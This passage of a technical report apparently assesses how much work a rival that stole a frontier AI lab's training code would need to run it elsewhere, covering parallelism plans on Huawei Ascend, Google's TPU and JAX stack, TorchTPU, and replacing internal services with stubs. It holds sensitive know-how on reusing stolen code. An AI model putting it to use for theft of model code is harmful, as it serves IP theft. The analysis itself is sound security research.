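| 12 × 64 | 15 GB | 48 | 19% |
| 6 × 128 | 24 GB | 24 | 17% |
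| 3 × 256 | 41 GB | 12 | 14% |

The memory figures assume BF16 weights, FP32 gradients and V3's optimiser formats, with the optimiser's data split among the copies of the model. Fewer stages mean less idle time but more duplicated parameters. DualPipe also requires an even number of stages, which rules out the last plan unless the rival changes the schedule. The 12-stage plan is the safest start because it leaves the most memory for activations, which take more space in BF16 than in V3's FP8, and keeps four experts on each device as in the original. With 61 layers, one stage needs six layers and the others five. The engineers could give the extra layer to the first stage, since V3's first three layers contain no experts and need less memory.

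Next, the rival checks the traffic between systems. Each die holds about 3.4 gigabytes of expert gradients. Summing them across five copies with the ring method requires each die to send about 5.5 gigabytes, which takes 0.2 seconds at 25 GB/s per die. A training step would take about 34 seconds at 30 percent utilisation, so the gradient traffic would add less than 1 percent to that time even if none of it overlapped with computation.

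Expert traffic stays inside each system. With BF16 in both directions, V3's experts perform 3,072 FLOPs per byte transferred, and the 910C needs at least 2,041 for its network to keep up with computation. The network is therefore fast enough without the four-node limit. The rival might still keep the limit at first, because DeepSeek tested the model with it and removing it would be a new experiment. It can apply the same restriction to eight groups of experts, even though the groups no longer correspond to nodes.

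The last step is to write new communication code, because the division of work between InfiniBand and NVLink has no purpose on the Unified Bus and the 20 reserved SMs have no counterpart. Zuo and colleagues describe the communication code that Huawei's engineers wrote to serve DeepSeek-R1. The chip's standard copying engine took too long to start each transfer, so the engineers made the vector cores write directly into other chips' memory. They also merged the arithmetic with the communication and reserved fixed buffers for incoming tokens.

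That code is designed for inference, so the rival would have to change it for training. Huawei sizes its two buffers for the largest number of tokens that could arrive. With 96 tokens on each of 320 dies, they take 645 megabytes together. Training handles thousands of tokens at once. With 4,096 tokens per die, four experts per die and 64 dies, the same formula gives 14 gigabytes for each buffer in BF16. The rival would have to process the tokens in smaller portions or manage memory differently, and would also need a backward pass. DeepEP-Ascend would save some of this work on the newer 950, but it does not support the 910C.

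### Automatic planners and simulators

Software can do much of the planning. Alpa, a research system from 2022, takes a model and a description of a cluster and searches for a good way to divide the model into pipeline stages and split the operations within each stage. It estimates how long many of the options would take to run and generates the program for the one with the shortest estimate. Engineers can also use simulators such as ASTRA-sim to predict how long a training step will take on a given network, which lets them compare plans without occupying the cluster.

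For a well-understood model, a simpler tool may be enough. Five choices for the number of stages, five for expert parallelism, four for tensor parallelism, and three each for batch size and recomputation give 900 plans. A short program can discard those that do not fit in memory and rank the rest by estimated time. The rival could then test the best ten for half an hour each on one CloudMatrix384. This would take 1,920 chip-hours, which is negligible next to a full training run. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* used such tests, running many layouts on real GPUs to find the fastest.

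To plan well, these tools need accurate hardware data, including measured kernel speeds, which the rival does not have until it has ported the kernels. Their estimates for MoE models also depend on how evenly the router spreads tokens, which changes during training. A planner can choose between existing collectives, but it does not supply a missing communication kernel or diagnose why HCCL hangs on a particular cluster.

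### How much is configuration and how much is new code

Moving training code to a different network may take almost no work if the chips stay the same. Zhao and colleagues compared V3's training on two InfiniBand layouts, one with eight separate networks per cluster and one with a single network. A training step took 19.93 seconds on the first and 19.95 on the second, because NCCL already handled the forwarding that the separate networks required. Ethernet needs more attention because its default routing can send several large flows over the same link and cause severe congestion, but the fix is mainly in the switch settings.

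Moving to another generation of Nvidia chips still mostly requires configuration changes, such as those between Nvidia's own plans for training DeepSeek-V3 on the H100 and the GB200. These changes take a few lines if the stolen framework supports all the options. But if the laboratory built its code around one plan, as DeepSeek did with DualPipe and 64-way expert parallelism, the engineers reusing it may also have to rewrite parts of the scheduler.

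On another vendor's chips, most of the parallelism plan can still be set through configuration. Most of the new code is in the kernels that send tokens to experts and collect the results, and in the schedule that overlaps this communication with computation. This code is a small part of the codebase, but it has a large effect on an MoE model's speed. DeepSeek estimates that communication and computation take equal time, so a port that doesn't overlap them could take almost twice as long per step, even if every arithmetic kernel were as fast as before.

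## Training code that depends on a lab's internal services

The internal services that training code calls run on the lab's own servers, so a thief who copies the code usually does not get the services. A thief who also copied the services' source code would still lack the databases and settings they need to work.

### What a run calls

| Service | What it does | If nothing answers the call | Public substitutes |
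|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Assigns machines and starts the program on all of them | The job never starts | Slurm, Kubernetes |
| Distributed storage | Holds the training text and checkpoints | The program cannot open its files | NFS, Lustre, DeepSeek's 3FS |
| Data loading | Finds, shuffles and delivers text to each chip | The first step waits or fails | Google's Grain, PyTorch's loaders |
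| Build system and shared repository | Supplies and compiles the libraries that the code imports | The code does not compile | Bazel, public package registries |
| Checkpoint service | Saves the state of the run and finds the latest copy | Training stops at the first save, or continues with no way back | PyTorch's checkpoint library |
| Machine-health service | Finds failed machines and replaces them | Nothing, until a machine fails | Nvidia's monitoring tools, plus scripts |
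| Experiment records | Store losses, settings and logs | An error, or a run without records | Weights & Biases, MLflow |
| Access credentials | Show that the job may use the other services | Every protected service refuses the call | The cloud provider's own system |

A missing library usually produces an error that names it, so engineers can work through such failures one at a time. They also need the right version of each library. Arcee, which trained its Trinity Large model on newly delivered Nvidia B300s, had to search through nightly builds of a package for one that worked (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). Stolen code normally lists the versions it needs, so a rival could skip this search unless the laboratory keeps its own modified copies of the libraries elsewhere.

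A lapsed licence can stop a training run even when the cluster works. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the 504-GPU cluster on which the Korean company Upstage trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. After technicians replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the affected machines could not join the training job. The job needed 60 machines at once, and automatic restarts failed for hours because too few were available.

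### DeepSeek's inference engine

DeepSeek has publicly described such a dependency in its inference engine, the software that serves finished models to users. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) dates the statement to April 2025. The company gave three reasons for not releasing the engine as it stood. The engine was based on an early copy of vLLM that DeepSeek had heavily modified for its own models. It was also closely tied to internal infrastructure, including proprietary cluster-management tools, so outsiders could not deploy it without substantial changes. Finally, DeepSeek lacked the staff to maintain a large public project. Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech* reports that the company shared parts of the technology instead of the full source code.

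The statement is about inference rather than training, and it shows only that the engine needed work before others could use it. A thief also would not care about maintaining a public project. DeepSeek later released DeepInfer without its cache system and load balancing. A rival could separate stolen code from the lab's internal services in much the same way, though without help from the people who wrote it.

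### Leaving Google's infrastructure

Google's services have fewer direct equivalents outside the company. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Yi Tay describes moving from Google, where he had spent most of his career, to Reka, a startup he co-founded. At Google, he worked mostly with Borg, which assigns jobs to machines; XManager, which launches and tracks experiments; and Colossus, a file system. He could reach everything from anywhere and had never had to set up a new environment for each cluster. Large TPU jobs can also depend on Pathways, Google's system for coordinating many TPUs.

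Reka rented clusters from several providers. Some clusters failed every few hours, and others had file systems so slow that saving a checkpoint could time out. On some, training slowed sharply whenever a colleague moved large amounts of data. Some providers deleted checkpoints by accident. The team built its own monitoring and checkpointing tools and installed its own file system.

Tay's favourite Google codebases, T5X and Mesh TensorFlow, were public, so Reka could have used them lawfully. Reka chose PyTorch because the Google code had little outside support, was partly obsolete and would have been hard to use for colleagues who had never worked at Google. A rival with stolen Google code might also choose PyTorch and copy only the methods from the stolen code.

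Code written at Google may also contain little protection against failures, because the services around it handle them. Tay recalls that someone there forgot to stop a job training a 20-billion-parameter model, and it ran for a month without failing. He was not sure whether the TPUs were more reliable or the infrastructure and hardware team handled failures without his noticing.

Kubernetes, which most cloud providers offer, is the nearest public counterpart to Borg. Google engineers created it, drawing many of its ideas from Borg. In both systems, a user describes the programs to run and the resources they need, and the system assigns the programs to machines, starts them and restarts any that fail. But Borg's job descriptions use its own configuration language and refer to Google's internal packages and identities, so a rival would have to rewrite them.

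Kubernetes also needs additions for training. Google designed it mainly for services whose parts can start separately, but a training job needs all its machines to start together. If only some start, NCCL can wait forever for the rest. Public add-ons such as Kueue and Volcano can delay a job until every machine is available.

Large laboratories often change Kubernetes further. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes replacing Kubernetes' standard database, etcd, and its scheduler with internal systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that Reflection wrote its own scheduler on top of Kubernetes. The scheduler grades machines by health and can move or interrupt less important jobs. It keeps two machines in each rack as spares, which do low-priority work until the main job needs them. Code that depends on these features would need changes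 even on another Kubernetes cluster.

### Laboratories that use public software

Many labs nevertheless depend mostly on software and services that a rival could download or rent. Arcee trained with a modified version of TorchTitan, a public PyTorch framework, on clusters managed by another company, Prime Intellect. Nvidia ran the reinforcement learning for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model with the public programs Slurm, Ray and vLLM, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Reflection kept its data in Google's commercial cloud storage, copied it to an ordinary network file system near the chips, and read it with Grain.

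A rival might need only new file paths, a new launch script and an account with a storage provider to run code like this. But the most advanced laboratories publish much less about their services, so their code may be less portable than these examples.

Public software also needs tuning before it works well on a large cluster. Nvidia's engineers cut the start-up time of Ray's coordination service from more than 30 minutes to 10, and the time spent compiling code at start-up from 38.8 minutes to 0.4. Solar Open's training job at first took more than eight hours to start on 60 machines, even though it ran well in tests on two to four. The storage system was receiving huge numbers of small, scattered reads instead of the long, continuous ones its users expected. Specialists from several companies compared their measurements to find the cause, then cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes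 by dividing the data files among the machines and changing the storage settings.

### Stubs and services that a rival must rebuild

Engineers can replace some services with a stub, a short function that accepts the same call and returns a harmless answer. A stub for experiment records can write each loss value to a local file. A permission check can always return "yes" if the rival controls the storage it protects. A small adapter can give each process its number and a list of the other machines, as the scheduler would.

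A stub is dangerous where training depends on the service's real response. If a stub reports every machine as healthy, the code will keep assigning work to broken machines. A checkpoint stub that reports success without saving anything causes no trouble until the first failure, when the run loses all its progress.

Other replacements work only at small scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that simulates the GPU parts of a job on CPUs, so that engineers can test the rest of the system and the services it calls. With this tool, engineers found that groups of machines using an early version of a protocol would take 9 seconds to agree on which groups were healthy when the job had 100,000 GPUs. They reduced this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. A rival testing a substitute on a few machines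 would probably miss such a delay.

### Failures during long runs

When one machine fails, the whole training run usually stops, because each chip depends on results from the others. The more chips a run uses, the more often this happens.

| Run | GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 480 | 56 hours | – |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 77% |
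| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 12 hours, including planned restarts | up to 97% |
| Meta | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new method |

The intervals for Beam, ByteDance and Meta's smaller run are calculated from the reported counts and rates, assuming eight GPUs per server at Meta. The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable. Beam's, for example, includes 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.

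To recover from a failure, the system has to detect it, stop the job, find a replacement machine, reconnect the chips, load the last checkpoint and repeat the training steps done since. For Beam, the median time from a failure to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. Training then took a median of 50 minutes to return to 95 percent of its normal speed, and in 19 cases it crashed again before fully recovering.

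When operators restarted Solar Open's training job by hand, the median interruption lasted 3.3 hours and the longest lasted 53, since failures also came at night and at weekends. With automatic restarts, the median was 1.9 hours, although only four of them succeeded. Beam's run lasted three weeks. If each of its 103 recoveries had taken 3.3 hours, they would have totaled 14 days instead of about 17 hours.

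Much of the saving comes from faster detection. ByteDance checks its network cards every 30 seconds, while PyTorch's default timeout would take about 10 minutes to reveal a crashed card. Meta's engineers caused about 1,500 failures to test their diagnostic tool, which identified the right server in 97.8 percent of cases. A rival with only the standard timeout would have to wait for it to expire and then search thousands of machines for the fault.

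With about 100,000 GPUs, even quick restarts of the whole job take up too much training time. A restart took Meta 10 minutes, which left only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a machine fails, its group restarts while the others continue, which cuts the delay to three minutes. The returning group copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero to that step, so that all groups finish it with the same weights. This recovery method is part of the training code, but it also needs an external service that tracks which groups are healthy.

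### Checkpoint intervals and silent faults

A laboratory's checkpoint interval may not suit a rival's cluster. If each save pauses training for a time δ and failures occur every M on average, a standard estimate of the share of time lost with a save every T is:

δ / T + T / (2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work repeated after failures. The total is smallest when T is √(2δM). During most of Solar Open's training, δ was about 18 seconds and M was 56.2 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes, but the total loss was only 2.2 percent.

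Suppose a rival's cluster fails every 4.7 hours, as Beam's did, and its slow storage takes five minutes per save. The best interval between saves would be 53 minutes, and the rival would lose about 19 percent of its time. If each save took 18 seconds, it would lose less than 5 percent.

Some faults corrupt the numbers in a training job without stopping it. In Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults on just seven servers caused 37 interruptions, and investigations took from several hours to multiple days. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes a simple protection for training on a US government supercomputer. Each process checks its loss and gradients for invalid numbers. If it finds any, the system stops the job, replaces the machine with a spare and restarts the job, so the invalid numbers do not reach a checkpoint.

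A rival with ported code would find such faults harder to diagnose, because its new kernels could produce the same symptoms as a broken chip. ByteDance has this problem even with its own code. Of 62 illegal memory accesses on its larger jobs in one month, 41 came from engineers' code and 21 from the infrastructure. Because either can be at fault, its recovery system can roll back the code as well as replace machines. A rival would have no earlier version that had run on its chips, so it would need to test the port thoroughly on a small cluster first.

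### How much a rival would have to build

ByteDance's recovery system gives a rough idea of the work involved in rebuilding these services. Five of its components, whose lengths Wan and colleagues report, total about 40,000 lines of code. Design documents would help a rival write something similar, and Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took documents about Google's cluster software. But the engineers who built the services also learned from failures on their own machines. For example, the repairs that raised Beam's goodput late in pretraining included better alert thresholds, hardware checks and checkpoint timing.

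A company that already trains models on thousands of chips has its own scheduler, storage and recovery system, so it mainly needs adapters between these and the stolen code. A rival with its first large cluster would lack these systems, roughly as Reka did when it started. Tay says Reka's small team matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in less than a year, but many of its members had already built strong models elsewhere.

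## Running Google's TPU training stack outside Google

Borg, Google's cluster manager, and Colossus, its file system, exist only inside Google, but much of the other software that trains models on TPUs is public or for rent. A rival that steals code written for TPUs can run it on TPUs, which depends mainly on access to the hardware, or compile it for other chips. Compiling it depends on how much of the code is specific to the TPU rather than ordinary JAX, Google's numerical programming library.

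### From a JAX program to TPU instructions

A training step in JAX is a Python function that takes the weights and a batch of text and returns new weights. JAX first traces the function by running it with placeholders, which have a shape and a number format but no values, and recording every operation. According to JAX's documentation, engineers can trace and compile a function from the shapes and formats alone.

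JAX then writes the operations in StableHLO, a language for array arithmetic that is not tied to any chip. A matrix multiplication in StableHLO specifies shapes, number formats and the dimensions to sum over, but not tile sizes or threads. Basile and colleagues count about 110 operations in StableHLO, compared with about 300 in PyTorch. Engineers can save a StableHLO program and compile it later. *Google TPUs Series*, a set of online presentations, lists StableHLO's compatibility guarantee as five years backward and two years forward.

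The XLA compiler turns StableHLO into code for one kind of chip. It merges neighbouring operations to avoid trips to main memory, sets each array's layout in memory, and orders the operations. To split work across many chips, the programmer arranges them in a grid with named axes and specifies which array dimensions to split along which axis. XLA then determines each chip's share and adds the necessary communication.

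Suppose eight chips form a grid of four by two. A layer multiplies 8,192 tokens of width 4,096 by a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, and the result by a matrix of 16,384 by 4,096. The programmer splits the tokens into four groups along the grid's first axis. Along the second axis, the programmer splits the first matrix in two by columns and the second matrix in two by rows. Each chip can multiply its 2,048 tokens by its half of the first matrix without data from the other chips. After the second multiplication, the two chips that share the same tokens each hold a partial sum, so XLA inserts an operation that adds the two. The Python code is the same whether this operation uses the links between neighbouring TPUs or becomes a call to NCCL on Nvidia GPUs.

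### Pallas kernels

Where the code XLA generates is too slow, engineers write kernels in Pallas, an extension of JAX. Pallas lets them, for example, merge operations that XLA cannot merge or control when data move between memories. According to JAX's *Pallas*, the extension supports both GPUs and TPUs, but with different functions for each.

Even the parts of Pallas that TPUs and GPUs share can behave differently on each chip. A kernel divides its work into a grid of steps. On a GPU, each step becomes an independent block of threads, according to *Know Your Enemy, Know Yourself, Supplement*, a blog post by the chip company HyperAccel. A TPU core normally runs the steps one after another, so a kernel can keep a running total from one step to the next. On a GPU, several steps could run at once and overwrite each other's totals.

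XLA cannot translate such a kernel for another chip. The kernel appears in the StableHLO program as a single call to a block of TPU-specific code, which XLA passes along without analyzing the calculation it performs.

Tuning a model for the TPU can make it run several times faster. Between April and June 2026, Google's engineers made Qwen 3.5, a Chinese MoE model, run about 3.1 times as fast on Ironwood TPUs when it was mostly generating text and about 4.7 times as fast when mostly reading prompts. These figures are for inference, and the engineers also changed how they divided the attention work among chips, so kernels account for only part of the gain.

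### Slices and Pathways

Google connects TPUs in fixed groups called slices, whose chips share fast links. A job that spans several host machines needs a whole slice. According to *Run Ray on TPU, Part 2* (Nardini and Peterson, 2026), if an engineer serving a large model leaves out the configuration line that gives the slice's shape, such as 4 × 4 for 16 chips, the scheduler may split the program across two slices, which have no fast links between them. The program then waits forever for its first collective operation to finish, rather than crashing.

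In ordinary JAX, every host machine runs its own copy of the program. With Pathways, a single Python program can control the chips in many slices. Google used Pathways to train PaLM in 2022 on 6,144 TPUs in two pods. A pod is the largest group of TPUs that the fast links can join. Each pod held a complete copy of the model and processed half of every batch, and the pods then exchanged gradients over the data-centre network. Code written for Pathways can assume that one program controls every chip. To run that code without Pathways, a rival would have to change how the code starts jobs, loads data and recovers from failures.

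| Part of the stack | Status |
|---|---|
| JAX, Pallas, StableHLO | Open source |
| XLA | Open source for CPUs and GPUs; Google supplies the TPU part as a compiled library, libtpu |
| MaxText, Google's JAX code for training language models | Open source |
| TorchTPU, which runs PyTorch on TPUs | Open source since October 2026 |
| Pathways | A Google Cloud service |
| Gemini's training code, private kernels, Borg, Colossus | Internal |

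Anyone can download libtpu, the library that contains the TPU compiler, from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A rival with TPUs therefore doesn't need to steal the compiler.

### Who can rent or buy TPUs

Outsiders have trained competitive models on TPUs. According to Google's open-source blog, an open research project trained Marin 32B with a fraction of the usual staff for a model of that size. The model ranked ahead of Google's Gemma 3 27B in the project's evaluations. The project published its code and data recipes, so a rival could lawfully learn from them how to train on TPUs.

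For years, Google kept most TPUs for itself and rented out the rest through its cloud. In July, Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google had begun to sell the chips for customers' own data centres. Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027, and Reuters' *La vente de puces d'IA n'a pas freiné Google dans la course* describes a similar partnership with Crux AI, which the investment firm Blackstone backs. The buyers now include Google's direct competitors. OpenAI said in October that it plans to buy TPUs, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

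A rival that stole Google's training code and rented TPUs from Google Cloud would depend on Google for its hardware. Google has less control over TPUs offered through other clouds or sold directly, although it still chooses the buyers and resellers. A rival with enough TPUs could keep the Pallas kernels, the number formats and most of the parallelism plan. It would still have to replace Google's internal services and, if its TPU slices had a different shape from Google's, adapt the parallelism plan.

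### Compiling TPU code for GPUs and other chips

| Part of the code | On an Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|
| Model, loss and optimiser in ordinary JAX | XLA recompiles them without changes |
| Instructions for splitting arrays | XLA accepts them, but the best split is usually different |
| Pallas kernels for TPUs | Engineers write new kernels or use plain JAX |
| Compiler flags for TPUs | Engineers remove them and tune the GPU's own flags |
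| Layer and batch sizes tuned for TPUs | They run, but may be slow |
| Slice shapes and calls to Pathways | Engineers write a new cluster set-up |

Google's MaxText runs the same model code on TPUs and Nvidia GPUs but lets the user choose the attention kernel. The fast choice is a Pallas kernel on a TPU and a kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library on a GPU. Code from a laboratory that trains only on TPUs would probably lack the GPU option, so a thief would have to add it. Adding GPU kernels is easier for common operations than for ones the laboratory invented, because JAX can call existing CUDA kernels.

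Code that splits arrays efficiently for one chip can also be slow on another. *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, a Google guide, gives a rule for tensor parallelism. Communication keeps up with computation only if the inner dimension of a feed-forward layer exceeds the number of chips in the group times the number of operations each chip can perform in the time it takes to send one byte. An Ironwood chip can perform about 11,500 operations in that time, so a group of four needs a dimension above 46,000. Llama 3 70B has a dimension of 28,672, enough for two chips but not four. An H100 performs only about 2,200 BF16 operations in the time NVLink takes to carry a byte, so the same rule would allow groups of up to 13 for this model.

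A plan written for Ironwood might therefore use fully sharded data parallelism, which the guide recommends for large models, instead of tensor parallelism. This method spreads the weights, gradients and optimiser data over many chips and fetches each layer's weights shortly before use. The plan would run on a GPU cluster, but would send much of that traffic over the slower links between nodes without taking advantage of the fast links within them. The rival can fix this by changing a few lines of code, because the splitting instructions are separate from the model, but it has to find the best settings by experiment.

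The same JAX code can also produce slightly different numbers on the two chips. By default, JAX rounds FP32 matrices to BF16 before multiplying them on a TPU, while recent Nvidia GPUs keep three more mantissa bits. The added precision should rarely harm a run. JAX's standard random-number generator makes it easier to compare results between the chips because it gives the same numbers on every chip for a given seed, but code written for TPUs often uses a faster generator without that guarantee.

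XLA can compile code only for chips that have a back end, the part of a compiler that generates a particular chip's instructions. A rival with Ascend chips would have to find or write one, or translate the code into a framework that Huawei supports. IREE, an open-source compiler, can compile JAX programs and might be a starting point for supporting a new chip, but IREE's *JAX integration* describes its JAX support as under development.

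### Moving PyTorch code to TPUs

A rival might instead have stolen PyTorch code written for GPUs and want to run it on TPUs. Google's first tool for this was PyTorch/XLA. VentureBeat's *Google’s Cloud TPUs now better support PyTorch* (2020) reported Google and Facebook's promise that it would run most standard PyTorch programs with minimal changes. In practice, it took more work. One anonymous researcher, commenting on Basile and colleagues' announcement of PyTorch/XLA's successor, described bugs, undocumented behaviour and training runs that silently hung after eight hours. In December 2025, Reuters' *Google works to erode Nvidia's software advantage with Meta's help* found that most developers still needed significant extra engineering to make TPUs perform as well as Nvidia's chips.

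TorchTPU is the successor. It makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device, so that moving a simple training script from a GPU means changing three lines that select the hardware. PyTorch normally works in eager mode, in which each operation starts as soon as the program calls it. TorchTPU has three eager modes and can also compile the whole model. Basile and colleagues timed one training step on one TPU in each mode:

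| Mode | How it works | Gemma 3 270M | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug Eager | Runs one operation at a time and waits for it to finish | 2.9 s | 3.4 s |
| Strict Eager | Starts one operation at a time without waiting | 0.64 s | 2.0 s |
| Fused Eager | Merges operations into larger pieces as they arrive | 0.29 s | 1.4 s |
| Compiled | Sends the whole model through XLA | 0.047 s | 0.85 s |

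In the compiled mode, a PyTorch tool called Dynamo records the model's operations. TorchTPU translates them into StableHLO and passes them to XLA, which then compiles them as it does JAX code. As the table shows, Gemma also ran without compilation, but even the fastest eager mode took about six times as long as the compiled mode.

Unlike PyTorch/XLA, TorchTPU also handles processes that don't all run the same code. In many PyTorch programs, the first process does extra work, such as logging, but XLA works best when every chip runs the same program. If the extra operation is compiled into the same piece as a collective, the first chip's version differs from the others', and the chips may wait for each other forever. TorchTPU prevents this by compiling each collective separately where necessary, but this gives XLA fewer chances to merge the collective with nearby work.

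To test how much existing code would run, the project's engineers downloaded 4,315 models from Hugging Face, a public model library. Of these, 2,968 (69 percent) ran on both a CPU and a TPU. Another 289 failed because they used one or more of 14 missing operations. Most of the rest failed because of problems in the scripts, the models or the test system. The test gives little evidence about speed or about whether a long training run would succeed.

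Basile and colleagues also described the software's limits in April 2026. XLA had to recompile the model when the text length or batch size changed, and the first training step was slow. TPUs were poorly suited to operations whose output size depends on the data, which some MoE code uses to select tokens. They were also poorly suited to code that relied on several CUDA streams, the separate queues that let a GPU compute and communicate at once. TorchTPU accepts custom kernels written in Pallas or JAX but not in CUDA, so a rival would have to rewrite the stolen code's fastest parts. The engineers also had not settled on a PyTorch equivalent of Pathways.

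Google released TorchTPU as open source in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier* (2026), Google reports a model FLOPs utilization of up to 52 percent for training Qwen 3 8B with TorchTitan, and near-linear scaling to 8,192 Ironwood chips. That utilization is high, but Qwen 3 8B is a small dense model, so it lacks the traffic between experts on different chips that makes frontier models hard to port. Support for VeRL, a common framework for reinforcement learning, is still in preview.

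Early users have mostly reported on inference. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* describes how Meta serves models through TorchTPU. Inferact, a startup, measured more than 700 tokens per second for one user of Kimi K3 on 16 Ironwood chips, compared with 452 for a published set-up on 16 Nvidia GB200s. The TPU test used a small draft model to speed up generation, so the chips may not account for the whole difference. Meta and Inferact both helped Google build the software.

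AI agents may reduce the remaining work. PyTorch's programme for the October conference where Google presented TorchTPU lists a Google talk on agents that move models from GPUs to TPUs and then tune them. If such agents work well, similar ones could probably port code from TPUs to GPUs.

### What a thief without TPUs would have

A thief with GPUs could probably get the ordinary JAX parts of stolen TPU code running soon after replacing the calls to internal services. The model, the training recipe and the gradient calculation would need few changes. Getting a large mixture-of-experts (MoE) model to train efficiently would take much longer, because the thief would need GPU kernels for attention and experts, a new way to exchange tokens between chips, and a new parallelism plan, though some of these could come from public libraries.

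The TPU-specific code would still help with this work. Pallas can run TPU kernels in a slow interpreter on CPUs, so engineers could compare each new GPU kernel's output with the original's. MaxText includes a tool that compiles a training step for TPUs the user does not have. If the stolen code worked with the public version of libtpu, the rival could compile it the same way to see how XLA divides the model, which collectives it inserts and how much memory each chip would need. Neither method shows how to make the code fast on a GPU.

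How easily a thief could reuse the code also depends on its framework. If the rival's chip supports PyTorch but has no XLA back end, PyTorch code written for TorchTPU would be easier to move than JAX code, as long as the PyTorch code contains few Pallas kernels. Google's internal teams have long used JAX, so code stolen from them would more likely need XLA or have to be translated into another framework.

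## Chinese labs' move from Nvidia chips to Huawei Ascend

Several Chinese developers have moved training work from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend. These are the closest cases to what a rival with stolen code would attempt. Most of these teams knew their own code well, and Huawei's engineers helped some of them. A rival would lack these advantages, so it would probably struggle more where these teams struggled.

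### The route from PyTorch to Ascend

Training code for large models usually builds on PyTorch, often with Nvidia's Megatron-LM on top, and Huawei designed its porting tools for that combination.

| Part of the code | On Nvidia chips | On Ascend chips | Work for the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch with the torch_npu extension | A few lines |
| Large-scale training library | Megatron-LM | Megatron-LM with MindSpeed | One import line, if the versions match |
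| Collectives | NCCL | HCCL | None for standard calls |
| Operator libraries, compiler, runtime | CUDA | CANN | Installation |
| Hand-written kernels | CUDA and PTX | Ascend C, Triton or TileLang | Rewriting |

The torch_npu extension makes the Ascend chip a PyTorch device called `npu`. When a program multiplies two matrices on that device, torch_npu calls the matching operation in CANN. An optional module redirects calls that name CUDA devices or NCCL to their Ascend counterparts while the program runs, so a simple script may need only two new import lines. Similarly, when a program imports MindSpeed, it replaces some of Megatron-LM's functions with versions written for Ascend.

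MindSpeed replaces specific functions in particular versions of Megatron-LM, so it can fail if a laboratory has renamed or restructured the code. It might fail on Reflection's training library, which began as a copy of Megatron-LM. It would not help with a library written from scratch, like DeepSeek's.

These tools also don't translate custom kernels. According to *SLAI T-Rex*, a complete Ascend C operator consists of a program for the host processor, which chooses tile sizes and memory movements, and a kernel that runs on the chip. Engineers must keep the two consistent. Until they have written the operator, they can build the same operation from a series of standard PyTorch operations that CANN already supports. The model then runs and can produce correct results, but it spends much of its time moving data between small steps.

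### Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei's Pangu Team describes its largest training effort in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). The model has 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, and 39 billion are active for each token. The team trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips with MindSpeed and Megatron, at an MFU of 30 percent. The team reports results close to those of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Pangu Ultra MoE scored 81.3 percent and R1 scored 79.8 percent.

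The team chose a model shape that suited the chips instead of porting an existing model. It first trained small models of about 20 billion parameters and found that those with 256 experts learned better than those with 64 or 128, while 512 experts added little. It then simulated about 10,000 combinations of depth, width and other dimensions, and looked for the best parallelism plan for each. The simulator adds up the estimated time of every calculation, memory access and transfer. For a small model on 128 chips, it predicted 3.03 seconds for a training step that took 3.40. After training the full model, the team repeated the comparison and found that a step predicted to take 15.49 seconds took 17.20.

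One of the eight best candidates had the same depth, width and number of experts as DeepSeek-V3. The winning design kept V3's 61 layers and 256 experts but widened the network from 7,168 to 7,680. Ascend chips have high arithmetic speed relative to their bandwidth, so they benefit from wider matrices. In the simulator, this difference in width and a similar one reduced the narrower models' throughput by 4 to 25 percent. A rival that trained V3's design unchanged on these chips would lose roughly that much throughput. If it widened the model instead, it would need new experiments to confirm that the recipe still worked.

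The team then had to tune the system to reach the speed that the simulator predicted. The team reports the gain after each group of changes, and the last column of the table converts each gain into MFU.

| Change, added in order | Speed relative to baseline | Implied MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 18.9% |
| Recomputing or offloading selected activations | 1.16 | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 1.29 | 24.3% |
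| Reducing delays on the host processor | 1.49 | 28.2% |
| Merging small kernels | 1.59 | 30.0% |

The conversion assumes that the baseline of 18.9 percent, which the team measured on about 4,000 chips, also holds for the larger cluster.

Reducing the time the accelerator spent waiting for the host processor gave the largest single improvement, a speed-up of about 16 percent over the previous stage. In PyTorch, a program on the host sends operations to the accelerator one after another, and the accelerator sits idle if the host falls behind. Expert layers make this worse because the host can't start the exchange until it receives the number of tokens going to each expert from the accelerator. The team moved a long matrix calculation to that point to keep the accelerator busy while the host caught up. It also tied processes to fixed processor cores and removed operations that forced the host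 and accelerator to wait for each other.

The team redesigned communication between chips because links between nodes were slower than links within them. Chips in the same position on different nodes first share their tokens, and each node then forwards the relevant ones to its own experts. The chips compute on one small batch while transferring data for another. The team reports that this overlap hides 95 percent of the communication and avoids the doubled parameter memory that DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule requires.

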